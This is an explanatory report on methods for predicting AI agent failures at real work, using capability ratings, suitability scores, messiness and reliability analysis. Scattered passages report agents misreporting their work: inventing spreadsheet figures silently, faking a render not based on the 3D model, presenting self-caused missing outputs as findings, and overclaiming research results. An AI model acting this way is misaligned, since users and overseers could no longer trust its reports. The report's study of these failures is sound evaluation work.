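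Employment data are a less direct check. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) found that the link between Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and slower employment growth was stronger in 2022–2025 than in 2019–2022, but could not show that AI was the cause. Gan also cites Lambert and Schindler, who found that occupations exposed to AI tend to be ones that people can do from home. When they accounted for remote work as well as AI exposure, the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply. Employment data are also a poor measure of failure rates because employers may cut jobs when AI does the work well, or keep them when somebody has to correct it.

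### The review for O\*NET

After reviewing the earlier studies, Putka and colleagues recommended in June 2026 a set of measures that O\*NET could publish itself.

Putka and colleagues doubt that human experts can judge the effect of AI on a job, because one person rarely knows both what the job involves and what AI can do. A claims handler may not know what AI can do, and an AI researcher may not know what claims handling involves. Averaging their ratings reduces individual quirks, but it can't supply knowledge that a whole group lacks. Putka and colleagues also consider usage data too narrow, because the data come from chat applications and organisations use AI in many other ways.

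Most studies also treat a job as a list of tasks and add up the scores. According to Putka and colleagues, this ignores how tasks depend on each other. It also leaves out what psychologists call contextual performance, such as helping colleagues or volunteering to train new staff. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect such behaviour less, so they warn that focusing narrowly on tasks may exaggerate AI's effect on whole occupations.

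The 16 proposed indices fall into four groups. Most come in pairs, with one index for automation, where AI acts without human approval, and one for augmentation, where AI assists a person who remains responsible.

| Group | What the four indices would rate |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | Whether AI can show the required level of knowledge; the same for skills; whether a listed software skill is related to AI; the same for skills named in job advertisements |
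| Task performance | Automation and augmentation of single tasks, and of an occupation's tasks taken together |
| Contextual performance | Automation and augmentation of single behaviours, such as mentoring, and of an occupation's behaviours taken together |
| Overall performance | Automation and augmentation of whole occupations, and of jobs as advertised |

The first two indices are the closest to job analysis, because the rater would use O\*NET's anchors to compare AI with the level an occupation requires. However, Putka and colleagues propose no index for abilities. In their model of job performance, lasting differences between people affect performance mainly by helping them acquire knowledge and skills, so measuring abilities as well would add little. This argument is less convincing for AI, because a language model can acquire a great deal of knowledge without the reasoning ability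 a person would need to learn it. Putka and colleagues note that an AI system may have impressive knowledge of a field and be unable to use it to do skilled work.

Several language models would produce the ratings, each running the same prompt more than once. A model can in principle combine knowledge of the job with knowledge of AI, and O\*NET could repeat the ratings cheaply as AI improves. Putka and colleagues would check whether the ratings are consistent between models and between runs, and whether they correlate as expected with each other, with earlier exposure measures and with expert ratings. None of these checks involves giving an AI system the task and recording the result. If the models overestimate what AI can do, and earlier measures do too, the indices could pass every check.

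### Why exposure does not predict failure

Exposure measures describe AI in general, or a broad type such as language models, so they give a task the same score whether a company plans to use the strongest current system or a small, cheap one. They also give every instance of a task the same score, whether it is a routine claim or one with a suspicious invoice.

The scores also usually fail to separate doing the work from judging it. An AI system may be able to draft a claim decision while a person still has to judge whether the decision is right, so high exposure can mean more drafts to check. In one of Gan's illustrations, software checks a fifth of the drafts and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% get checked. If the number of drafts doubles, software still checks a fifth but people can't check any more than before, so only 40% get checked. Gan calls the two kinds of work execution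 and evaluation, and scored all of O\*NET's tasks on how far they consist of execution. On 200 randomly chosen tasks, Gan's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average ratings of four people, although the four disagreed considerably among themselves.

To predict failure, a company has to measure what a particular system can do, rather than consider AI in general. Prunty and colleagues measured the capabilities of particular systems and then connected the results to workplace activities.

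### Capability minus demand

Prunty and colleagues gave six AI systems their demand-rated benchmark questions, and used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate its level on the eight merged capabilities. For every capability that a question requires, their model calculates a margin:

margin = capability − demand

Both quantities are on a logarithmic scale, so one more level of demand multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7. A capability with a demand of 0 drops out. The model then combines the margins into one number and converts it into a probability:

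z = α + combined margin

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The constant α sets the overall chance of success when the combined margin is zero.

The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a broad assumption about each capability and revises it using the results. The starting assumption puts about 95% of the probability between levels 1.4 and 4.6. The method produces a range of plausible levels for each capability, which stays wide if the questions provide little information about that capability.

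Most questions require several capabilities, so a single wrong answer doesn't show which one was lacking. The model estimates each capability from patterns across thousands of answers. If a system keeps failing questions with high planning demands, whatever else they require, its estimated planning level falls. This is an advantage over ADeLe's ability profiles, which can count one failure against several abilities.

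### From a compensatory rule to the weakest link

The model also needs a rule for combining the margins. The two extremes are a fully compensatory rule, which averages them, and a weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest. Prunty and colleagues give an example of each. Someone who often forgets intentions may compensate by planning carefully, but excellent spatial reasoning won't help someone drive if they have never learned to operate a car.

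One formula, called a soft minimum, covers both extremes and everything between them:

z = α − (1 ÷ τ) × ln[(1 ÷ K) × Σ e^(−τ × margin)]

K is the number of capabilities the question requires. As τ approaches zero, the formula approaches the average margin, and as τ grows, it approaches the lowest margin.

Suppose the insurance company's agent has a margin of +3 for written comprehension, +2 for deductive reasoning and −2 for problem sensitivity, and α is zero. The table shows how much the prediction depends on τ.

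| τ | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 (average of the margins) | 73% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 19% |
| Very large (weakest link) | 12% |

The ratings and the agent are the same in every row, but the company would probably give the agent this claim if it believed the first row and withhold it if it believed any of the last three.

Prunty and colleagues used τ = 1. Because the formula averages inside the brackets, this setting departs further from a weakest-link rule when a task requires many capabilities. If a system falls two levels short on one capability and exceeds the demand by two levels on the others, its predicted chance of success is 28% when the task requires three capabilities and 49% when it requires eight. Under a strict weakest-link rule, it would be 12% in both cases. Under the formula used, listing more easy demands can raise the predicted chance of success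 even though the task hasn't changed.

### Tests on synthetic systems

Nobody knows the true capabilities of a real AI system, so Prunty and colleagues first tested the method on 20 invented ones. They assigned each a capability profile, simulated its answers to the benchmark questions, and checked whether the method could recover the profile from the answers.

With τ = 0, the true and recovered levels correlated at 0.79 on average, but at only 0.61 for the worst-recovered capability. Almost every question required that capability, so its effect was hard to separate from those of the others. With τ = 1, the average rose to 0.84 and the lowest correlation to 0.76. With τ = 2, the average was 0.85, but the lowest fell to 0.72. Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 as the best compromise.

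This shows that the method can work if its assumptions are true. But the researchers used τ = 1 both to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the result doesn't show that this value describes how AI systems succeed and fail. They acknowledge this and leave the question of how capabilities combine on real tasks to later work. That work could, for example, fit the model with several values of τ to part of a real system's results and see which value best predicts the rest.

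The constant α caused another difficulty, because adding one level to all of a system's capabilities and subtracting one from α leaves every prediction unchanged. When each invented system had its own α, the model recovered the shape of the profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92, but hardly recovered their overall levels, with a correlation of 0.12. Using one α for all the systems raised the correlation for levels to 0.98. However, a system's level then has meaning only relative to the others in the same analysis, so the levels of existing systems may shift if a company adds a new one and runs the analysis again.

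The eight capabilities were also harder to tell apart in the real systems. By one measure, the data could separate an average of 5.2 of them, compared with 6.7 for the invented systems.

### Profiles of six systems

The table gives the overall results and the estimated levels for four of the eight capabilities.

| System | Correct answers | Semantic memory | Language | Action planning and simulation | Object permanence |
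|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 6.25 | 5.03 | 4.25 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 6.12 | 4.96 | 2.37 | 0.11 |
| o4-mini | 62% | 6.34 | 2.90 | 1.63 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 6.17 | 2.22 | 1.34 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 5.73 | 4.93 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 2.95 | 4.07 | 2.31 | 1.58 |

On average, the systems were strongest in semantic memory, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning, instrumental reasoning (working out how actions and objects can bring about a result) and object permanence. Prunty and colleagues conclude that the two strongest systems stand out for planning and handling information but differ little from the rest in knowledge and language.

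That is only partly true of language, where the estimates range from 2.22 to 5.03. Oddly, GPT-4o-mini also gets a much higher level than o4-mini, which answered far more questions correctly. This may be because the questions have low language demands, so they provide little evidence of performance on harder language.

Some of the estimated levels are higher than any demand the systems were tested on. Five of the six systems have a semantic memory level above 5.7, but no question had a demand of 5 on any merged capability, and few reached 4. The estimates rest on the assumption that the chance of success keeps changing in the same way at higher demands. A company also cannot compare these levels directly with a task's demand, because the chance of success also depends on α.

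### How employees weighted the abilities

To find out what work requires, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six broad areas, from warehouse work to programming. They collected 539 responses, 125 through companies and the rest online, and kept 410 after removing incomplete or careless ones. The questionnaire took about half an hour:

1. Employees chose the five activities most important to their job from a list of 18, such as checking, coding and building rapport.
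2. They ranked the five and estimated the hours they spent on each.
3. They read definitions and examples of all 18 original capabilities, and took a quiz on them.
4. For each activity, they imagined equipping a robot helper and picked the five capabilities it would need most.
5. They divided 100 points among those five.

Capabilities that an employee didn't pick counted as zero. The researchers then averaged the points for each activity.

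Planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and procedural memory (remembering how to carry out learned tasks) got the most points for nearly every activity. Activities differed mainly in the less important capabilities. Social understanding, for example, got more points for activities that involve other people, and pattern recognition got more for analytical ones. The tables of weights for different areas of work were also similar, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.77.

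### From weights to a suitability score

Prunty and colleagues converted the average points into weights, w, that add up to 1. An AI system's suitability for an activity is

S = (Σ w × θ^p)^(1/p)

where θ is the system's capability before taking logarithms and p controls how far strengths make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, they do so fully. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest capability counts. Prunty and colleagues used p = 0, for which the formula becomes a geometric mean. On the logarithmic scale, that is simply the weighted average of the system's capability levels.

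If an activity gives equal weight to two capabilities, a system with levels of 6 and 0 has an average score of 3.0, and one with levels of 3 and 2.8 has an average of 2.9. The first system scores higher, although it is likely to fail whenever the activity requires more than a trivial level of the second capability. A weakest-link score would be 0 for the first system and 2.8 for the second.

This formula and the soft minimum belong to the same family, and τ = 1 corresponds to p = −1. The researchers therefore estimated the capabilities under one rule and scored the activities under a more forgiving one. They defend this by treating p as the decision-maker's choice. But whether careful reading can make up for missing a false date depends on the claim, not on a manager's preferences. The choice made little difference to the ranking here, since changing p from 0 to −1 would reverse, on average,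 only one or two of the 15 pairs of systems.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. The other four systems had overlapping scores, and their order changed somewhat for social activities. For example, GPT-4o-mini led the four for building rapport. The exact order is uncertain because, for a typical activity, fewer than six of the 15 pairs of systems had clearly separate ranges of plausible scores.

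### Work or the questionnaire?

Prunty and colleagues attribute the stable ranking to the common core of requirements. If nearly every activity needs planning, knowledge and language, the system that is best at those will be best at nearly everything.

There is some evidence that the core is real. Employees recruited through companies and those recruited online gave similar weights, with an average correlation of 0.80 across activities. Agreement was much weaker for tool use (0.34) and coding (0.23), and only about 20 people rated coding. But both groups filled in the same questionnaire, so a bias in its design would affect them equally.

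The design could easily have made the activities look alike. "Problem solving" covers both repairing a conveyor belt and calming an angry customer, and averaging over such different cases removes much of what distinguishes them. Also, employees could pick only five capabilities and probably picked those they were aware of using. Prunty and colleagues note that employees seldom chose object permanence, spatial reasoning or metacognition (judging one's own thinking), perhaps because they use these without conscious attention.

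However, Gemini 3.1 Pro might have ranked first even with a perfect questionnaire. Its estimated level is higher than Gemini 3 Flash's on six of the eight capabilities, including a lead of 1.88 in planning, and it trails by no more than 0.26 on the other two. Almost any set of weights would put it first, so the stable ranking is weak evidence about the work itself. A better test would compare systems with opposite strengths and use questions about specific duties instead of broad activities.

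Prunty and colleagues started on the second part. They interviewed experienced employees at one company about particular duties, such as informing customers about their rights, and calculated a separate score for each duty. They also used 35 questionnaire responses from the same company to map its activities by importance and suitability. On this map, communicating and researching were the clearest opportunities for AI. But the map divides the activities at the median, so about half will always count as relatively suitable, even if AI systems do all of them badly.

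### What a suitability score leaves out

The main limitation is that the employees rated importance rather than demand, so the scores rank systems but don't give a probability of success. Routine and suspicious claims could get identical weights, because reading, reasoning and noticing problems are essential to both. A system would then get the same suitability score for both, even if it handled almost every routine claim correctly and missed most of the suspicious ones.

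A system's score for an activity may not predict whether it can perform that activity, as tool use shows. Prunty and colleagues define tool use as using physical tools or machines, or handling objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores at least 4.1 for every activity, including tool use, while none of the four weakest systems scores above about 3.4 for any activity. A language model cannot handle physical objects, but this doesn't lower its score because the list of capabilities doesn't include strength or dexterity.

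The model already contains most of what a real prediction needs. If the insurance company rated the demands of its claims with the same rubrics used for the benchmark questions, it could enter those ratings into the formula for the chance of success. Prunty and colleagues recommend this extension. The company would still have to check the resulting probabilities, since τ and α come from simulations and benchmark questions rather than insurance work.

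Prunty and colleagues did not compare their scores with the results of any deployment, which could reveal errors that the scores alone do not show. Averaged over the six systems, coding ranked 11th of the 18 activities for suitability, below listening and building rapport, although programmers already use language models widely. The researchers suggest a possible reason, which is that human programmers depend heavily on planning and procedural memory, while an AI system may write the same code by recognising patterns. If so, the weights would fairly describe how people program but be a poor guide to whether the system's code will work.

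## Causes of failure that ability ratings leave out

Other researchers have recorded how AI agents fail at realistic work. Ability ratings could have predicted some of those failures, but others came from causes that a list of abilities doesn't cover, such as a missing file, an unsuitable tool or a tendency not to report problems.

### Epoch's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks based on its staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt without human help. Epoch graded the output by the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham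 and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that, among newer models, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were nearly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

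The index didn't predict the 17-point gap, but ability profiles might have, because two models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167). The choice of tasks matters too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in 11 domains, including law, finance and chip design. Luck could also explain part of a gap measured on a handful of tasks.

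In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. From a high rating for critical thinking demands, Epoch might have predicted that the model could misread its results. Epoch could not have identified the cause from that rating, but a second look at the failed runs could have revealed the wrong setting.

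### People and agents on the same tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared how people and agents work. They used O\*NET to find skills that computer-based occupations share, then chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. For each task, they hired three freelancers with relevant experience and ran four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands that used different models. They recorded the actions of both people and agents, used a language model to group them into steps, and matched the people's steps with the agents' steps.

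People and agents shared 83% of their steps and almost always took them in the same order, but the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. On tasks where both succeeded, the agents took 88% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two versions of OpenHands cost $0.94 and $2.39.

Although the steps matched, the methods differed greatly. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including graphic design, while people mostly used visual software. A person laying out a web page can see whether it looks right, but an agent writing the code has to work out how the page will look, unless it checks the result. The same step can therefore make different demands on a person and an agent, as in the earlier objection that AI may do a task another way.

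An agent asked to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet failed to extract them, filled the spreadsheet with plausible invented numbers and didn't mention the problem. A rating for visual perception could have predicted trouble with the bills, but not the invented numbers. It might also have led a company to pay for a new model when it only needed better instructions. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent a description of how people did the task, it viewed the bills one by one and completed the spreadsheet correctly.

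These agents date from 2025 and current ones are much stronger, so the gap in success rates is probably out of date.

### Professional and paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's output with another professional's, without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that these graders rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons.

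The same model scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports more recent scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

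Both benchmarks measure professional work, so a label like "professional" does little to help predict success. GDPval's tasks come with detailed instructions and usually produce a document, spreadsheet or slides. A freelance project may require a working 3D model or a video that matches a soundtrack.

One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on the 3D model. A high demand for spatial reasoning might have predicted the poor model, but an ability rating would not have predicted the faked picture.

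The Center also tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent, which it adjusted to match the human acceptance rate on earlier systems. When applied to newer systems, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. To detect the faked bathroom picture, a judge had to open the 3D file and inspect the model, and current agents are weak at operating that kind of software. A company that uses an AI judge to count failures may therefore miss the ones that look most like finished work.

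### Length and accumulated error

If an insurance claim takes 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete 37% of claims without an error. If it catches and corrects half its mistakes, the share rises to 61%. The claim could still have low ratings for every ability, because every step could be easy.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to do tasks and how often agents succeed at them. Toby Ord, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), found that its data fitted a simple model in which an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of human working time. If the agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take people h hours, then for a task that takes t hours:

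chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 71% of half-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks.

METR's tasks mostly involve software, however. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly as human working time increased. The agents could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Human working time is therefore a better guide to risk within one kind of work than across many kinds. ADeLe's volume scale, which is also based on human time, may have the same limitation.

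### Missing or conflicting information

People who rate the abilities a task requires usually assume that the performer has the necessary information. If a customer hasn't sent the repair invoice for an insurance claim, better deductive reasoning won't settle the claim, and the agent should ask for the invoice. The file may also contain two versions of the policy, with nothing to show which was in force on the day of the accident.

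OpenAI tested the effect of missing context by shortening GDPval's instructions, so that the model had to work out more for itself. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions, even though the work was the same.

Much of the context in a company may be unwritten. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on private software from real companies, each with its own rules and ways of writing code. The best combination, Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, had a success rate of 38.8%. That figure doesn't show how many failures came from unfamiliar rules, because the tasks may also be hard in other ways. Rerunning the agents with the rules written out would help separate the two causes.

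An agent may also replace the information it was given with information from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user supplied, so it searched the web and used other copies. The reports were public, so this may have done no harm. But a claims agent that did the same with a customer's policy could apply the standard terms from the insurer's website and miss an exclusion in the customer's contract.

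### Tools and scaffolding

A calculator removes most of a task's demand for number facility, while a website that only works with a mouse adds a demand for operating a computer. What an agent can do also depends on its scaffolding, the software around the model that manages its instructions, tools and memory.

For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to review the work and send it back for changes, because the first tended to be too optimistic about its own output. The Center found that this improved the results. Its newer results combine better models with stronger scaffolding, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project while the other models had $50, so the rise in success rates can't be attributed to the models alone.

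Wang and colleagues give a clearer example of a single obstacle. Manus failed a data analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders to find the right files. Once a person had collected the files, it produced a correct spreadsheet and finished the analysis 68.7% faster than the person working alone. A description of how people did the task didn't help here, although it had solved the problem with the bills. Both runs demanded the same data analysis, so a rating of that demand would have predicted the same result for both.

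These limits can change quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computer programs, in about half the time GPT-5.6 Sol took to score 65.7%. A company that changes the model or its tools will have to measure the new combination.

### Different results from the same task

Suppose the insurance company's agent handles 80% of claims correctly. If it always succeeds on the same 80 claims in every 100, a perfect set of ratings could reach an AUROC of 1. But if it has an 80% chance of success on every claim, no ratings could be expected to do better than 0.5.

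Repeated runs would distinguish the two situations. If the agent processed each claim eight times, it would get all eight runs right for 80% of claims in the first situation but only 17% in the second (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17).

Real agents can fall between these extremes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) had agents handle simulated customer service requests. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail requests on a single attempt, but when it attempted each request eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than 25% of them. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may well be more consistent. But a benchmark that gives each system one attempt per task, as Epoch's October test did, cannot show how consistently a system succeeds.

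Specific Labs' design is better suited to measuring consistency. Specific Labs scored 640 runs, eight for each of eight combinations of model and scaffolding on each of ten tasks. Users seem to care about consistency, since Prunty and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of 81,000 people in which reliability was the top concern.

### Tendencies that cause failure

The invented bill figures and the faked bathroom picture both involved a propensity, or tendency. More of an ability rarely hurts, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, an agent that never asks customers for missing documents will guess, while one that asks about everything will annoy them and save no time.

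Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, represent this with an ideal band. For each question, a language model uses a rubric with levels from −3 to +3 to estimate the lowest and highest amounts of a propensity that still allow success. The chance of success is then

C × σ(a(θ − lower limit)) × σ(a(upper limit − θ))

where θ is the system's propensity, σ is again an S-shaped function, a sets how sharply success falls at the edges of the band, and C makes the chance reach 1 in the middle. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes an ordinary comparison between ability and demand.

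In one example, a system chooses between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, at $15. The ideal band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With the basic setting for the parameter *a*, a system at −1 would be certain to succeed, one at 1 would have about a 54% chance, and one at 3 would have about a 4% chance.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (answering questions beyond one's knowledge). The last is the most relevant to office work. They pushed models from six families toward both ends of each propensity and found that propensities measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Propensities and capabilities together predicted results better than either did alone.

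This is good evidence that researchers can measure propensities and use them to make predictions. It doesn't show how often propensities cause failures at work, because the researchers deliberately shifted the models' propensities and used easy questions so that a lack of ability would not affect the results.

Other evidence suggests that overconfidence is common in more demanding work. In Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, agents tried to discover a new training technique as good as one human researchers had published. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, but according to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise".

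### METR's messiness ratings

METR made an early attempt to rate features like these. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues noted that their test tasks were tidier than most real work. They listed 16 features that make a task "messy" and gave each task one point for each feature it had. The features include:

- a mistake can't be undone
- the surroundings change while the agent works
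- the agent has to look for information that it wasn't given
- the instructions don't say exactly how the work will be judged
- resources are limited
- the agent has to coordinate with others in real time.

None of these is an ability, although some create a demand for one. Looking for missing information, for instance, requires an agent to recognise what it doesn't know.

Kwa and colleagues predicted each task's success rate from how long it took people, then checked whether messiness explained the remaining differences. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length alone would predict. An agent expected to succeed on 70% of tasks of a certain length would therefore succeed on about 46% of those that were three points messier.

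The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 points on the messiness scale and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Applying the 8-point figure to work that messy would be a guess. The score also gives every feature the same weight, although whether mistakes can be undone matters little for an agent that makes none. Messiness did not seem to slow progress, since models improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks.

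METR later studied one of these features, the way work is judged. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor test coverage. The same work could therefore count as a success or a failure depending on whether the task's requirements included those unwritten standards.

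### Critical incidents

METR's researchers chose their 16 features in advance. The critical incident technique, which Ackerman recommends for designing tests, instead finds causes in accounts of real successes and failures. The psychologist John Flanagan developed it from his work for the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War. In *The Critical Incident Technique* (1954), he describes an early study of why 1,000 trainee pilots had failed flight training. Many of the official reasons were stock phrases such as "poor judgment", which were of little use to psychologists. A low rating on a broad ability can be just as unhelpful in explaining why an AI agent failed.

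The technique has five steps:

1. State the aim of the activity.
2. Decide who will observe it, and which incidents they should report.
3. Collect accounts of what happened, what the person did and why it helped or harmed the result.
4. Sort the incidents into categories.
5. Interpret the categories, taking account of any bias in the sample.

Flanagan suggested collecting incidents until another 100 added only two or three new kinds of behaviour. Andersson and Nilsson (1964), in *Studies in the Reliability and Validity of the Critical Incident Technique*, tested the method on the work of grocery store managers. After sorting a fairly small share of the incidents, they needed few new categories, which suggests that the method can cover a job well with a limited number of incidents.

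For an AI agent, each account of a failure would include the files and tools the agent had, what it did, where it first went wrong and what would have prevented the failure. Accounts of successes are equally useful. If the agent once noticed that an invoice was missing and asked for it, the company knows it can do so and can look for what was different when it didn't.

Critical incidents don't show how common each cause is, since people report only what they notice and remember. Plausible-looking invented figures might never be reported. To find them, the company would also have to check a random sample of claims that seemed to go well.

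### Cognitive task analysis

Experts often find it hard to explain how they do their work, because they no longer think about every step. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for drawing out what they notice and how they decide. One of the best known is the critical decision method, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor described in *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (1989). The interviewer and the expert:

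1. choose a difficult case that the expert handled
2. go through what happened and put it on a timeline
3. mark each point where the expert made a decision or changed their view of the situation
4. discuss what the expert noticed, wanted and considered at each point
5. ask what would have happened if some detail had been different, or if a beginner had been in charge.

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method with experienced nurses in intensive care units for newborns. The nurses described many early signs of infection that the medical literature did not mention. A rating of problem sensitivity would show that the job requires noticing such signs, but not what they are.

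There is also evidence that cognitive task analysis is useful for training. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013), in *Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training*, combined earlier studies and found that people trained with material from these analyses outperformed those with other training by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. This large effect concerns how well people learn, so it doesn't show that cognitive task analysis can predict failures.

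An experienced claims handler might say they were suspicious of an invoice dated before the accident but would have ignored a one-day difference, because garages often mistype dates. The company could then give its agent the same claim with different invoice dates and see whether the agent's decision changes when the handler's would.

Interviewing the agent would be less reliable. Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct their agents' steps from records of the work, but the reconstructed steps often just repeated the user's instructions. One was listed as extracting data from five receipts, when the agent had made up the entries.

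### Human reliability analysis

Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people will make mistakes. One method, HEART, which J. C. Williams introduced in 1986, rates the conditions of the work as well as the task:

1. Choose the general type of task that fits best. Each has a basic error rate, such as 2% for routine, highly practised work.
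2. Identify conditions that make errors more likely. HEART lists 38, each with a maximum multiplier, such as 11 for a shortage of time.
3. Judge how strongly each condition applies, from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply the basic error rate by the effect of each condition.

The effect of a condition is

(maximum multiplier − 1) × strength + 1

Suppose a person checks routine claims with a base error rate of 2%, and two conditions make errors more likely. The information they work from is very poor, which has a maximum multiplier of 3 and applies at full strength. Their work also gets little independent checking, which has the same maximum but applies at half strength, so its multiplier is 2, halfway between 1 (no effect) and 3. The estimated error rate is then 2% × 3 × 2 = 12%, even if the task demands no more reading or reasoning than before.

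In *The Validation of Three Human Reliability Quantification Techniques* (Kirwan et al., 1997), 30 assessors used HEART or one of two other methods to estimate error rates that were already known. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true rate, and 38% were within a factor of 3. This accuracy may be enough to identify the most dangerous part of a procedure, but if the estimated error rate is 2%, the true rate could easily be 6%, which would greatly change how many claims a company should check.

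HEART's numbers describe people, so there is no reason to expect them to fit AI agents, which don't get tired but may be much more sensitive to a badly formatted file. But a company can measure multipliers more easily for an agent than for people, by running it on the same claims with and without a condition. If the agent fails on 4% of claims when the files are complete and 12% when a document is missing, the multiplier is 3. The company would also have to test combinations of conditions, because a missing document and a confusing policy together may cause more or fewer failures than multiplying their separate multipliers would predict.

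## How to rate a deployment task and test the prediction

Prunty and colleagues think that ratings of what a task demands of people can mislead when applied to AI, and that only a comparison with real deployments can show where. The insurance company could make that comparison for its claims agent with a few hundred settled claims, predictions written down in advance, and some of its handlers' time.

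### Choosing the claims and describing the agent

The company should sample individual claims, because a rating of the claims handler's job doesn't show how one claim differs from another. Zhou and colleagues add that a small variation in a task can lead to a very different outcome. Settled claims are the most convenient, since the company already has a decision to compare with the agent's and no customer is waiting. The company has to restore each file to its state on the day the claim arrived, because later letters may reveal the decision to the agent.

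Suppose the company draws 600 settled claims at random, uses 200 to set up its predictor and keeps 400 for the test. If 5% of claims are suspicious, the test will include only about 20 of them. The company can add an extra batch of suspicious claims, but it should report those results separately so that they don't distort the overall success rate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that running an agent more times can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

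Milletarì and Kundu evaluate a fixed combination of model, surrounding software and environment. The company should likewise record the model's version, its instructions, its tools, the files it can open and any time limit. Prunty and colleagues measured models without tools and note that a tool can make up for a missing ability. For example, a program that keeps track of things in the background can supply object permanence.

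A small program that compares every date in a file would make it much easier for the claims agent to notice a false invoice. Raters should ignore that program when they judge how demanding a claim is, but the company should leave it on when it measures the agent. The program then counts only once, as part of the agent's ability.

### Rating the claims

Three handlers who have practised with the anchored scales separately rate 60 of the set-up claims before discussing them. Language models then rate all 600, and the company uses the handlers' ratings to check and correct the models' ratings.

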